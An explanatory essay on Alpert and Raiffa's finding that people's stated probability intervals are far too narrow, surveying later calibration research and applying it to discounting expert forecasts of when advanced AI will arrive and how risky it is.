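# Alpert and Raiffa's finding on overconfident intervals, and its use in judging AI risk estimates

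## What Alpert and Raiffa measured and what they found

People who give a range for a quantity they do not know usually make it too narrow. Psychologists call this overprecision, meaning excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, two decision analysts at Harvard, provided the best-known demonstration. In a 1969 manuscript, they described asking students for ranges that should have missed the truth about 2% of the time, but the ranges missed it more than 40% of the time. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the result to warn against confident estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how much harm it will do.

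Alpert and Raiffa were interested in a practical problem in decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice into options, possible outcomes and the probability of each outcome. Somebody has to supply the probabilities, often an expert with no training in estimating them, who must say how high a cost might run or how low demand might fall. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, published in print in 1982 and online in 2013, Alpert and Raiffa asked how well untrained people do this, whether their errors tend in a consistent direction, and whether they can be taught to do better. The draft was already well known by 1976, when Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips called it "surely the most referenced rough draft in the literature of decision making" and tabulated its results group by group in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the field for the US Department of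 Defense.

### Five numbers about eggs

A typical question asks for total US egg production, in millions. (*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) uses it as an example for readers concerned with human extinction.) Few students can have known the figure. Alpert and Raiffa asked each student for five numbers rather than a single guess, which together roughly describe the spread of the student's uncertainty.

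An imaginary student thinks the true number of eggs a year is as likely to be above 30 billion as below it, so 30 billion is the student's median. The student gives the truth a 25% chance of being below 20 billion and a 75% chance of being below 45 billion. The student also gives it a 1% chance of being below 5 billion and a 1% chance of being above 120 billion. These five numbers are called fractiles. The p fractile is the value that a person thinks the truth has probability p of falling below, so 20 billion is the student's .25 fractile and 120 billion is the .99 fractile. The range between the .01 and .99 fractiles, here 5 to 120 billion, is the 98% interval. Such intervals should miss the truth 2% of the time, 1% on each side.

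If the true figure turned out to be 130 billion, that alone would not show a fault in the student's judgment, since one answer in fifty should be wrong. It takes many answers to assess calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things to which a person gives 80%, 80% should prove true. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who gives a probability of .7 to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 turn out to be true. Something is plainly wrong with the set of judgments, even though no single one can be refuted.

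Researchers use a few simple measures to score ranges. The hit rate is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. The surprise index is the share of true values that fall outside the most extreme fractiles a person has stated. For 98% intervals, the hit rate should be 98% and the surprise index 2%. The interquartile index is the share of true values that fall between the .25 and .75 fractiles (20 to 45 billion, for the imaginary student), and it should be 50%.

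None of these measures shows how much people know. A high surprise index shows that they misjudged how much they knew. A student who knows nothing about farming can be perfectly calibrated by giving very wide ranges, and an agricultural economist can do badly by giving ranges that are narrow and slightly off. People can even improve their calibration by giving less useful answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that someone who answers every question with the overall proportion of true statements will look very well calibrated but convey nothing about which statements are true.

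### Four ways of asking for the extremes

Alpert and Raiffa's subjects were students in courses at the Harvard Business School. All of them knew the fundamentals of decision analysis, so the result is hard to attribute to confusion about what a fractile is. Each student answered ten questions and gave the .25, .50 and .75 fractiles for each, but the wording of the outer bounds differed between subgroups. Some students gave the .01 and .99 fractiles. Others gave the .001 and .999 fractiles, the "minimum possible value" and "maximum possible value", or values that would be "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high". Lichtenstein and colleagues report the results as follows.

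| Outer bounds | Answers | Surprises if calibrated | Surprises found |
|---|---|---|---|
| .01 and .99 fractiles | 880 | 2% | 46% |
| .001 and .999 fractiles | 500 | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | 700 | none | 47% |
| Astonishingly low and high | 700 | no fixed figure | 38% |

In the subgroup asked for the .001 and .999 fractiles, 500 answers should have produced one surprise but produced about 200. True values should exceed a .999 bound one-tenth as often as a .99 bound, but surprises were almost as common with the .999 bound. Under the "possible" wording, no true value should ever exceed the maximum, yet nearly half fell outside the students' bounds. Different students answered under each wording, so the gap between 46% and 40% may only reflect differences between the groups. The similarity of the four results matters more, because the wordings asked for such different degrees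 of certainty. The students seem to have had one rough idea of where the plausible values stopped, and they wrote it down whatever the wording.

The middle of the distribution was too tight as well. Half of the true values should have fallen inside the interquartile ranges, but in aggregate twice as many fell outside as inside. Alpert and Raiffa also tested whether the surprises came only from people's inability to imagine extremes. For a few students, on questions about proportions, they fitted a smooth curve (a beta distribution, which suits quantities between 0 and 1) to the .25, .50 and .75 fractiles, then read the extreme fractiles off the curve instead of using the students' own. The number of surprises did not fall, because a curve fitted to a central range that is too narrow will have tails that are too narrow as well.

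The results were quite different for two of the ten questions, which asked about the student group itself, for example what share of those filling in the questionnaire preferred bourbon to Scotch. On these two, only 17% of the true values were surprises and 58% fell in the interquartile range, so those ranges were if anything a little cautious. If the 17% holds for the students who gave .01 and .99 fractiles, their surprise rate on the other eight questions must have been about 53% to give the overall average of 46%.

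There are at least two plausible reasons for the difference. Students know something about their classmates, and a proportion must lie between 0 and 100%, whereas a guess about eggs can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. In 1975, Selvidge asked students only about proportions of this kind and found 10% surprises from people who gave five fractiles and 7% from people who gave seven. But Schaefer and Borcherding also used proportions drawn from the student group in 1973, and their 22 subjects began with 39% surprises. So the type of question matters a good deal, but it doesn't determine the rate of surprises by itself.

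Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that experiments which put a few items to many people can give misleading results, because one deceptive item will fool nearly everyone. The 880 answers in the table come from about 88 students answering each of ten questions, so they are not 880 separate tests of human judgment. Ten different questions might have given a noticeably different percentage, though they would be unlikely to have given 2%.

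### Telling students to spread their ranges

Discouraged by the number of surprises, Alpert and Raiffa tried to reduce it through teaching. Three more groups of students answered ten questions, then received a long report that explained the results and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" Moore (2013), in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, quotes another plea: "Be honest with yourselves! Admit what you don't know!" The students then answered ten new questions.

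After the training, surprises fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups, which together gave 1,670 answers in each round. The third group came from a decision analysis course for students of other departments. Its surprise rate started much lower, at 21%, and fell to 9% on 600 answers a round. Writers often quote the pooled figures for all three groups, a drop from 34% to 19%.

The improvement is more encouraging for the middle of the distribution than for the tails. After one lesson, the interquartile index rose from 33% to 44% in the two larger groups and from 36% to 43% in the other, not far from the correct 50%. The students' 98% intervals still missed almost ten times too often, even though the students had just seen their own errors and knew which way to correct them. Some of the gain may not be due to learning, since the second round used new questions and an easier set would also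 have reduced the number of misses.

Longer training worked somewhat better. Schaefer and Borcherding's subjects went from 39% surprises to 12% over four sessions with extensive feedback. Pickhardt and Wallace repeated Alpert and Raiffa's experiment in 1974 with variations. They gave two groups feedback after every session for five or six sessions, and surprises fell from 32% to 20% in one group and from 46% to 24% in the other. They also offered some students course credit for good answers, but this made no difference to the number of surprises, which suggests that the students were not simply careless.

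### Conflicting versions of the headline number

Later accounts of the experiment give different figures for its main result. Lichtenstein and colleagues, working from the 1969 draft, report 46% surprises on 880 answers for the students who stated .01 and .99 fractiles. Yudkowsky, citing the 1982 chapter, reports 426 surprises in 1,000 answers. At ten questions each, the groups would have had 88 and 100 students. Pooling the four wordings in the 1976 table gives 43%, very close to Yudkowsky's 42.6%, but that pool holds 2,780 answers and mixes bounds meant to express quite different degrees of certainty. Perhaps Alpert and Raiffa revised their data or their grouping between draft and print. The discrepancy is unresolved, but it changes little. A calibrated group would have had about 18 surprises in 880 answers, or 20 in 1,000, and both accounts report more than twenty times as many.

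A third version is simply wrong, or at least does not fit the others. Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence, wrote in the *New Yorker* that the correct figures fell inside the students' 98% ranges less than a third of the time. That would mean a surprise index above 67%, and no group in the 1976 table comes near it. A third is about the share of true values that fell inside the *interquartile* ranges, so the likeliest explanation is that the two measures changed places in the retelling. (Moore also dates the experiment to 1982, the year of publication.)

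### Other subjects and other questions

One experiment on Harvard students is weak evidence by itself, but Lichtenstein and colleagues gathered about a dozen comparable studies and concluded that 20 to 50% of true values fall outside the .01 and .99 fractiles. They called the bias "nearly universal". Their table also includes some figures below that range. Selvidge found 10% and 7%, and in 1975 Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found 5% among people who answered in probabilities or odds instead of fractiles. These figures show that "20 to 50%" is the usual result of asking for fractiles rather than a constant of human nature, but they do not overturn the summary, since even the lowest is more than double the 2% expected with perfect calibration.

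Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips later updated the review to cover work up to 1980 and published it as *Calibration of probabilities* (1982), a chapter in the collection *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The range is still 20 to 50% in the summary of the June 1981 version, which Daily Speculations reprinted in *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023). According to the same summary, overconfidence on questions with discrete answers, such as whether a statement is true, grows with the difficulty of the task.

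In 1974, Hession and McCarthy ran an experiment similar to Alpert and Raiffa's first round, with 37 graduate students and 55 quantities. They told the students to check that their interquartile range held half of the probability. Most of those who checked then made the range narrower. The group ended with 47% surprises and only 25% of the true values in the interquartile range, so the reminder to be consistent had apparently made the overconfidence worse.

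The most discouraging study in the review is Brown's, from 1973, because its subjects did badly even with relevant data in front of them. Brown gave 31 subjects 14 questions, with extensive historical data for each. For example, subjects estimating the US consumer price index for December 1970 had its value for every quarter from March 1962 to June 1970. Even so, 42% of the true values were surprises. For 11 of the 14 questions, a subject who had used the lowest figure in the history as the .01 fractile and the highest as the .99 fractile would have had no surprises. In the other three, the history rose or fell without a break, and any simple continuation of the trend came close to the truth. Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that the subjects must have relied heavily on their own mistaken knowledge. Brown's questions are also closer to forecasting than almanac questions are, since the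 subjects had to extend a series beyond the data.

Better knowledge seems to help when it bears directly on the answer. Pickhardt and Wallace put 32 graduate students through a simulated production schedule and had them assess events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The surprise rate was 32% for events three days ahead, 24% for two days and 7% for one. The students did not improve with practice over the game's 17 simulated days. In 1974, Pitz asked people for the two values that divided their uncertainty into equal thirds, so a third of the true answers should have fallen in the middle range. The share that did was 23% for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people. People knew the last subject well, and their ranges for it were too wide rather than too narrow.

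### The weather forecasters

The clearest exception in the review is weather forecasting. Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for five fractiles of the next day's high temperature. The outermost were .125 and .875, so 25% of the true values should have fallen outside them. The actual figures were 27% in one experiment, with 132 assessments, and 21% in the other, with 432. The interquartile indices were 45% and 54%. Lichtenstein and colleagues remark that these forecasters had fewer surprises in the outer 25% of their distributions than most of Alpert and Raiffa's subjects had in the outer 2%.

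Forecasters also did well on rain. The US Weather Bureau collected precipitation forecasts from across the country in 1967 and 1968. For the period just ahead, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only three percentage points. Murphy credited the forecasters' years of experience with probabilities. Their conditions for learning are hard to improve on, because they face the same kind of question every working day and find out the answer soon after.

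But meteorologists do not always do this well. In 1971, Staël von Holstein had 28 participants spread their probabilities over fixed ranges of temperature and rainfall, some of them up to five days ahead. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that 30% of the results were surprises, when 2% should have been, which is about as bad as many groups of students. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not say whether the good results came from training, experience, special instructions or the particular quantities involved. Murphy and Winkler's forecasters, who were tested on 75% intervals, showed that they could judge a one-in-four chance of being wrong about tomorrow's temperature. Nobody in those experiments had to state a bound that would fail one time in a hundred, which is where the Harvard students did worst.

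Lichtenstein and colleagues were already worried about what this meant for estimates of catastrophic risk. The government's study of nuclear reactor safety, led by Norman Rasmussen, relied at each level on failure rates with stated 5% and 95% limits. They argued that if people had set those limits by judgment, the limits were probably too close together. They also argued that the errors would compound as the analysis, in which a mistake could mean a nuclear disaster, combined one level with the next.

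## Why stated intervals are too narrow

The word "overconfidence" covers at least three different mistakes, and a person can make one without making the others. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call them overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Overestimation is thinking you got five quiz questions right when you got three, and overplacement is thinking you came top of the class when you came in the middle. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, even an unflattering one. Someone who keeps feeling 99% sure of having failed an exam, and keeps passing, is both overprecise and too pessimistic.

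Moore and Healy measured all three in one experiment. In it, 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University took 18 quizzes of ten questions each, which were easy, medium or very hard. Before and after each quiz, the students divided 100% probability among the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for another participant picked at random. On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 of a point on average, but thought they had done worse relative to the other participant than they really had. On easy quizzes, both errors were reversed.

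Overprecision did not reverse like this, and confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty. For each set of probabilities, Moore and Healy took the range of scores that came closest to holding 90% of the total. These ranges held 90.5% on average but contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. The hit rate was lowest, at 55%, before the students had seen the quiz. Moore and Healy explain the reversals by arguing that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. They acknowledge that this theory does little to predict when overprecision will occur.

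### Two-choice questions

Much of the early evidence for overconfidence came from questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People choose an answer and give a probability, from 50% to 100%, that they are right. Moore and Healy object that this format cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that absinthe is a liqueur (overprecision) is the same as being too sure of having answered correctly (overestimation).

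The results also depend heavily on how the questions are chosen. If a quiz asks whether Rome or New York is further north, most people will choose New York with some confidence because it is colder, and climate is a good guide for most pairs of cities. But Rome is slightly further north. Quiz writers like such questions because the answers are surprising, but too many of them will make people who reason sensibly look overconfident. The remedy is to draw questions at random from a defined class, such as all pairs of large cities, so that the usual clues fail as often in the quiz as they do in the world.

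A second distortion comes from sorting questions by difficulty after the fact. The "hard" group will contain many questions on which people's clues happened to mislead them, so confidence will exceed accuracy there even if nobody has any general bias. In *Overconfidence*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) ran three experiments designed to separate real biases from statistical effects that appear whenever judgment is imperfect. They found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions. The overconfidence that remained varied with the subject matter but not with difficulty, so the older finding that overconfidence grows with difficulty may be partly an artefact. When they asked for intervals, however, overconfidence was still pronounced.

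### Random error or bias

A low hit rate does not quite prove that intervals are too narrow on average. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, show that random errors in setting the width can also lower the hit rate. Suppose a person's belief about the year of Charles Darwin's birth follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15.6 years. If the belief is well founded, the right 80% interval is the best guess plus or minus 20 years, because 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre.

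People can't judge their own uncertainty exactly. Suppose the correct 80% interval is plus or minus 20 years, but a person says plus or minus 15 years half the time and plus or minus 25 years the other half. The average width is correct, but the narrower interval captures the truth 66% of the time and the wider one 89%, for an average of about 78%. Narrowing the interval loses 14 percentage points and widening it gains only 9, because the probability density is lower further from the center. Unbiased errors in width therefore make people look overconfident.

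Inconsistent interval widths don't make people look very overconfident, though. If the person wavered between widths of 10 and 30 years instead, the hit rate would still be about 71%. Even if half the intervals had no width and the other half were twice as wide as they should be, the hit rate would be about 49%.

Soll and Klayman separated random error from bias by comparing the average error that people's intervals imply with the average error of their guesses. For a normal distribution, an 80% interval of plus or minus 20 years implies that the best guess will be off by about 12 years on average. If a person's guesses are actually off by 31 years on average, their intervals are only 40% as wide as they need to be. In this comparison, unlike in a hit rate, intervals that are too wide offset those that are too narrow, so any remaining shortfall is bias.

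When Soll and Klayman asked people for 80% intervals, the wording of the question made a large difference. In the range format, a person gives one interval and is 80% sure that the truth lies inside it. In the two-point format, the person gives a low value that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding, then separately a high value that it has a 90% chance of falling below. This leaves a 10% chance that the truth lies beyond each end, so the two formats ask for practically the same thing. But the intervals contained the truth 39% of the time in the range format and 57% of the time in the two-point format.

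Bias was the main cause of the misses, and some intervals were only 40% as wide as good calibration required. In the Darwin example, an interval that narrow would be plus or minus 8 years and have a 39% chance of containing the truth, the same as the hit rate in the range format.

Soll and Klayman also found that overconfidence differed substantially between subject areas, and between men and women (men were more overconfident in the 1999 experiments). Because overconfidence varies so much by format, subject area and person, nobody can correct a stated interval by multiplying its width by a standard factor.

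Asking for the bounds separately may help because people then search their memory for different evidence each time. They have to think of reasons the date might be early to set the low bound, and reasons it might be late to set the high bound. Someone asked for a single range can think of one plausible date and add a few years to each side.

### Small samples from memory

The psychologists Hansson, Juslin and Winman offer a more exact explanation of why the format matters in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*. People are often fairly realistic when they judge the probability of a given statement but extremely overconfident when they have to produce an interval. In their model, which they develop further in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), people correctly describe the information they have but wrongly assume that the few cases they can recall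 have the same properties as the whole population.

Suppose someone has to estimate the population of an unfamiliar country and can recall the populations of four similar ones. The range from the smallest of the four to the largest feels safe because it covers every case the person knows, but it will miss the true value 40% of the time. The range spanned by *n* random cases covers, on average, only (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the distribution they came from, which is 60% for four cases. The person would need 19 cases for the range to cover 90%.

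Suppose instead that someone else supplies the range and asks how likely the population is to lie between 20 and 60 million. The person answering can give the share of remembered cases that fall in that range. With four cases the answer will be rough but right on average, so the same memory, used in the same way, gives unbiased probabilities even though it gives biased intervals.

Small samples can't be the whole explanation. Moore and Healy's students assigned probabilities to fixed scores instead of producing intervals, and they were still overprecise. Their bias was smaller than in most interval studies, as one would expect if small samples account for some of it.

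### Accuracy against informativeness

On another account, narrow intervals show little about people's confidence. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found in the 1990s that people care about both accuracy and informativeness when they give intervals and when they judge other people's. Suppose one person estimates that a house will sell for $480,000 to $520,000, and another says $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second estimate was correct, but many people would still think the first was better. On this view, people asked for a 90% interval give the kind of range that would be helpful in everyday conversation, and they may be far less than 90% sure of it.

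*When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments in which the width of people's intervals hardly changed with the level of confidence requested. Alpert and Raiffa's students had likewise given similar bounds under four different wordings. When Teigen and Jørgensen asked people how confident they were in their own 90% intervals, the answer could be 50% or less. Elsewhere, people who had just given ten 90% intervals estimated that about six of them contained the truth, rather than the nine they should have expected if they had meant the intervals literally.

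The account also helps explain why the question's format matters. A narrow range is more informative than a wide one, so people asked for a range have a reason to narrow it. They have no such reason when asked how likely it is that the population exceeds 60 million, because an answer of 95% is no more specific than 50%.

A person who understands a request for a 90% interval and gives a 50% interval has still answered wrongly, and anyone who relies on the interval will be misled just as badly, whatever the reason. Defenders of the account can concede this and still say that giving narrow intervals is sensible in most conversations, and that experiments give people little reason to stop. Paying people for well-calibrated intervals is hard. For example, if the prize goes to those who are right exactly nine times in ten, the best strategy is to give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain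 to be wrong.

But people are overconfident even when they are paid to report honest probabilities. Moore and Healy used a scoring rule under which students maximised their expected earnings by reporting their honest beliefs, and the students were still too sure of the scores they thought most likely. People also overestimate how many of their intervals contain the true value. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report a consistent finding that these estimates fall between the requested confidence and the actual hit rate.

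This suggests that the error has two parts. Say people give 90% intervals, privately expect 60% of them to be right, and are right 45% of the time. The wish to be informative could explain the drop from 90% to 60%, but the drop from 60% to 45% is a mistake about how much they know. The first drop can easily be the larger one. A low hit rate for stated ranges is therefore a poor measure of how overconfident someone is, though it is a good measure of how far to trust the ranges.

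### Allowing for one's own ignorance

Alpert and Raiffa told their students to admit what they didn't know. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) present evidence that people do admit their lack of knowledge but don't know how to account for it in their estimates.

They studied quantities that vary in the world, such as the commuting times of workers in a city. A person estimating the commute of a randomly chosen worker faces two kinds of uncertainty. Commutes differ from worker to worker (aleatory uncertainty), and the person doesn't know exactly how they differ (epistemic uncertainty). A well-calibrated distribution has to allow for both, so it must be wider than the person's best guess at the spread of commutes.

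In the first experiment, 594 people recruited online spread their probabilities over fixed categories of commuting time, household income, education, home price and daily high temperature. The researchers drew the cities at random, so trick questions cannot explain the results. On average, people's distributions were only slightly more concentrated than the real ones. That left no allowance for ignorance, and confidence exceeded accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Telling some participants the median for each city helped them put their distributions in the right place, but those distributions were no narrower than those of people who had to guess. In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants a helpful fact for three questions and then openly withheld it for the next three. This had no measurable effect on how widely participants spread their probabilities.

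The third experiment, with 960 people, isolated the mistake. One group picked the commuting-time category they thought was most common in a city, then estimated the chance that a random worker fell into it. The other group estimated the share of workers in the most common category, whichever that was. The first group should have given lower figures, because they might have picked the wrong category. Someone who is 60% sure they picked the right category, and who thinks the most common category holds 40% of workers and any other holds 20%, should answer 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20%, or 32%.

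Across all the topics, the first group's average answer was 41% and the second group's was 42%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The second group was nearly right, since the most common category held 41%. But the categories the first group picked held only 28%.

The first group took some account of their doubts. Those who told the researchers they were unsure of their choice gave lower probabilities, as they should. But those who said they were very sure gave higher probabilities than the second group, which makes no sense, because being certain of the category can at most remove the need to lower the probability. Soll and colleagues think that people average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. Only participants who were "not at all confident" in their choice gave well-calibrated probabilities.

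This may also resolve a puzzle from an earlier study. In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance events with known probabilities, such as where a ball will land after bouncing through rows of pegs. People's distributions were wider than the true ones, the apparent opposite of overprecision, but they were also centred in the wrong place and not wide enough to make up for it.

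### What experts do better

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether people give better intervals on subjects they know, using 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group served as experts on one subject and novices on the other. The researchers told them to expect about four of their 40 intervals to miss the correct answer.

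On questions that asked for a percentage, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, which was not a reliable difference. The experts knew more, and the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth. Their intervals would have contained the truth more often if they had been as wide as the novices', but the experts made them narrower, which offset almost all of the advantage.

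On questions about quantities, such as IBM's revenue, experts' intervals were again better centred but this time no narrower, and they contained the true value 43% of the time, against 36% for novices. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this is an exception, because the true values for the IT questions averaged more than 27 billion and students may have found it hard to make their intervals wide enough for such large numbers. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and expertise may still help a little with such questions. Even so, the experts missed more than half the time, when they should have missed one time in ten.

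Most other studies of professionals found similar results. McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Russo and Schoemaker on people in advertising, petroleum and money management, whose 90% and 95% intervals usually contained the true value 40 to 60% of the time. They also cite a comparison of professional and amateur exchange rate forecasts that found no difference in hit rates. Auditors estimating account balances did much better, with 98% intervals that contained the true value 93% of the time, but the experimenters had trained them in detail in probability, and they had a chance to revise their answers.

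Few people seem to expect this from experts. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students guessed that novices' intervals would contain the true value 48% of the time, which was close to the actual rate, and that experts' intervals would contain it about 75% of the time. They correctly predicted that experts would give narrower and better-centred intervals.

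Experts and their clients may both get this wrong because a client can see immediately whether an interval is narrow enough to be useful, but finding out whether it contains the truth may take years. Experts who avoid overconfidence tend to get more regular feedback. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as groups with little or no overconfidence, and all three regularly learn how their judgments turned out.

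## The argument from narrow intervals to AI forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could wipe out humanity, used Alpert and Raiffa's result in a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes. The chapter opens with an imaginary explosive, Substance P, which will destroy the planet if a strong enough radio signal reaches it. The leading expert puts the threshold at around 4,000 terawatts, is 99% confident that it lies above 500 and 99% confident that it lies below 80,000, and calls 10 terawatts impossible.

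That 98% interval may be too narrow, even though its upper bound is 160 times its lower bound, because the Harvard students' 98% intervals missed the truth more than 40% of the time. If the true value is below the lower bound here, everyone could die. Yudkowsky argues that a competent risk analyst might well ask for such a range and take the answer at face value.

### A million to one

Yudkowsky also proposes a discount for single probabilities. When an expert puts the odds against an event at "a million to one" without actuarial data or a precise, well-confirmed model, Yudkowsky thinks the odds are probably more like twenty to one. This conversion, which he says is not exact, raises the chance of the event almost 50,000-fold, from one in a million to about 5%.

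Alpert and Raiffa's experiment can't support a discount that large, because the most extreme probability they asked about was one in a thousand. Yudkowsky also cites better evidence, from an experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1977. Participants said which of two causes of death was more common, then gave the odds that they were right. At odds of up to 3 to 1, they were correct about as often as they expected. Their accuracy hardly improved between 3 to 1 and 100 to 1, and it rose only slowly above 100 to 1.

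| Odds stated | Correct if calibrated | Correct in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% |

Answers that should have been wrong at most once in a million times were wrong one time in ten. Stated odds of a million to one therefore correspond to actual odds of nine to one in this data, so Yudkowsky's twenty to one slightly overstates the expert's reliability. Extreme odds were not rare, since almost a quarter of all the judgments were above 100 to 1.

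The choice of questions probably explains some of the errors. In the experiment, 30% of people gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide is more common than suicide, when in fact suicide is more common. Newspapers report murders far more than suicides, so the wrong answer feels obvious, as it does when people are asked whether Rome or New York is farther north. But anyone who gives odds of a million to one should allow for the chance that the question is misleading.

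The discount does not apply to every small number. A lottery ticket can have a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and ticket sellers would go bankrupt if that figure were badly wrong. But calculation alone is not enough to exempt an estimate. Lord Kelvin calculated from well-established theories that the Earth could not be even 40 million years old. The physicists behind the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. Estimates of the danger from advanced AI are not exempt either, because there are no past AI extinctions to count and nobody has a well-confirmed model of how a much more capable system would behave.

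Yudkowsky calls calibration research "dangerous knowledge" because people are tempted to apply it only to their opponents. Someone who recalls experts' overconfidence only when an expert disagrees with them becomes harder to persuade, and would have been better off not knowing about the research. Yudkowsky therefore avoids discussing it until he has explained confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

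He also disowned one of his own forecasts, in which he had given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By 2006 this seemed to him "complete gibberish", even though the forecast still had 19 years to run, because he could no longer see where the numbers had come from or why he had thought he could give such a tight range.

### From quiz questions to AI dates

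The chapter doesn't spell out how a quiz about egg production bears on AI. The argument needs roughly these steps:

1. When people state ranges for quantities they don't know, the truth falls outside far too often.
2. People who forecast AI are like the people in the experiments.
3. Questions about AI are at least as hard as the experimenters' questions, and forecasters get little feedback on their answers.
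4. Forecasters are therefore probably too confident about AI, and readers should discount their stated confidence.

The argument fits timeline estimates best. A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated capability, such as doing every job better and more cheaply than people. The date is an unknown quantity, like egg production, so a forecaster can give fractiles for it.

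There is strong evidence that people state ranges that are too narrow, but the size of the error depends on how the question is asked. People make smaller errors when they assign probabilities to ranges someone else has chosen than when they produce the ranges themselves. The stated confidence of a forecaster who says "2030 to 2036, 90% sure" therefore deserves less trust than that of one who has given a probability for each of several fixed dates.

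AI forecasters are often experts, but experts don't usually give better intervals. Yudkowsky cites a 1976 study in which Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But all seven were judging the same embankment, so one shared mistake could have misled them all. AI forecasters predicting the date of a single event could also share a mistake, so agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent forecasts.

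It is hard to say whether AI questions are more difficult than quiz questions. A quiz question about US egg production has a definite answer, but two people who forecast "human-level AI" may mean different things by it. On the other hand, one common explanation for overconfidence in quizzes is that the questions were chosen because their obvious answers are wrong, and this does not apply to questions about the arrival of AI.

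The lack of feedback is a stronger reason for doubt. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the risk of human extinction and similar disasters as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Unlike a weather forecaster, someone who makes a forecast about AI in 2050 may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

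Forecasters do get quick feedback on some AI questions, such as how well the best model will score on a given test by the end of the year. This may improve their next forecast of a test score, but there is little sign so far that it shows whom to trust about the long run. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had 169 participants, including experts on the threats and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero.

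So it is reasonable to discount a typical forecaster's confidence, but the right discount depends on the person. Someone who knows about the experiments may already have doubled the width of their range, and a reader who doubles it again could easily make it too wide. Still, knowing about the problem seldom removes it entirely. Alpert and Raiffa found that training reduced their students' overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

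### Both ends of the range

Correcting for overconfidence means widening a forecaster's range, which adds probability to both earlier and later dates for AI. Overconfidence alone is therefore not a reason to expect AI later than forecasters say, though people sometimes treat it as one.

Suppose someone is 80% sure that a certain kind of AI will arrive in 2 to 10 years, with a 10% chance that it comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later. Suppose also that their belief follows a normal distribution in the logarithm of time, so that half as long and twice as long as the median are equally likely. The median is then the square root of 2 × 10, or about 4.5 years. (The logarithm is needed because doubling the range on an ordinary scale would give minus 2 to 14 years, and AI cannot arrive two years ago.)

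The original range runs from the median divided by 2.24 to the median multiplied by 2.24. Doubling its width on the logarithmic scale squares that factor, giving 5, so the new 80% interval runs from about 0.9 to 22 years.

| | Original belief | After doubling the width |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval | 2 to 10 years | 0.9 to 22 years |
| Median | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Arrival within 1 year | 0.9% | 12% |
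| Arrival within 2 years | 10% | 26% |
| Arrival after 10 years | 10% | 26% |
| Arrival after 20 years | 0.9% | 12% |

The correction leaves the median arrival date for AI unchanged. Someone who wants more time to prepare can point to the 26% chance that AI takes more than 10 years, but has to accept an equal chance that it takes less than two. The probabilities of extreme dates change most, with the chance of arrival within a year rising from remote to about one in eight.

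Widening the range does move the average date, from about 5.4 years to about 9.8, because the late tail stretches much further from the median than the early tail can. A forecaster who reports an average will therefore seem to expect AI more than four years later, even though they have only become less certain. This is one reason to report the median and the two ends of the range separately.

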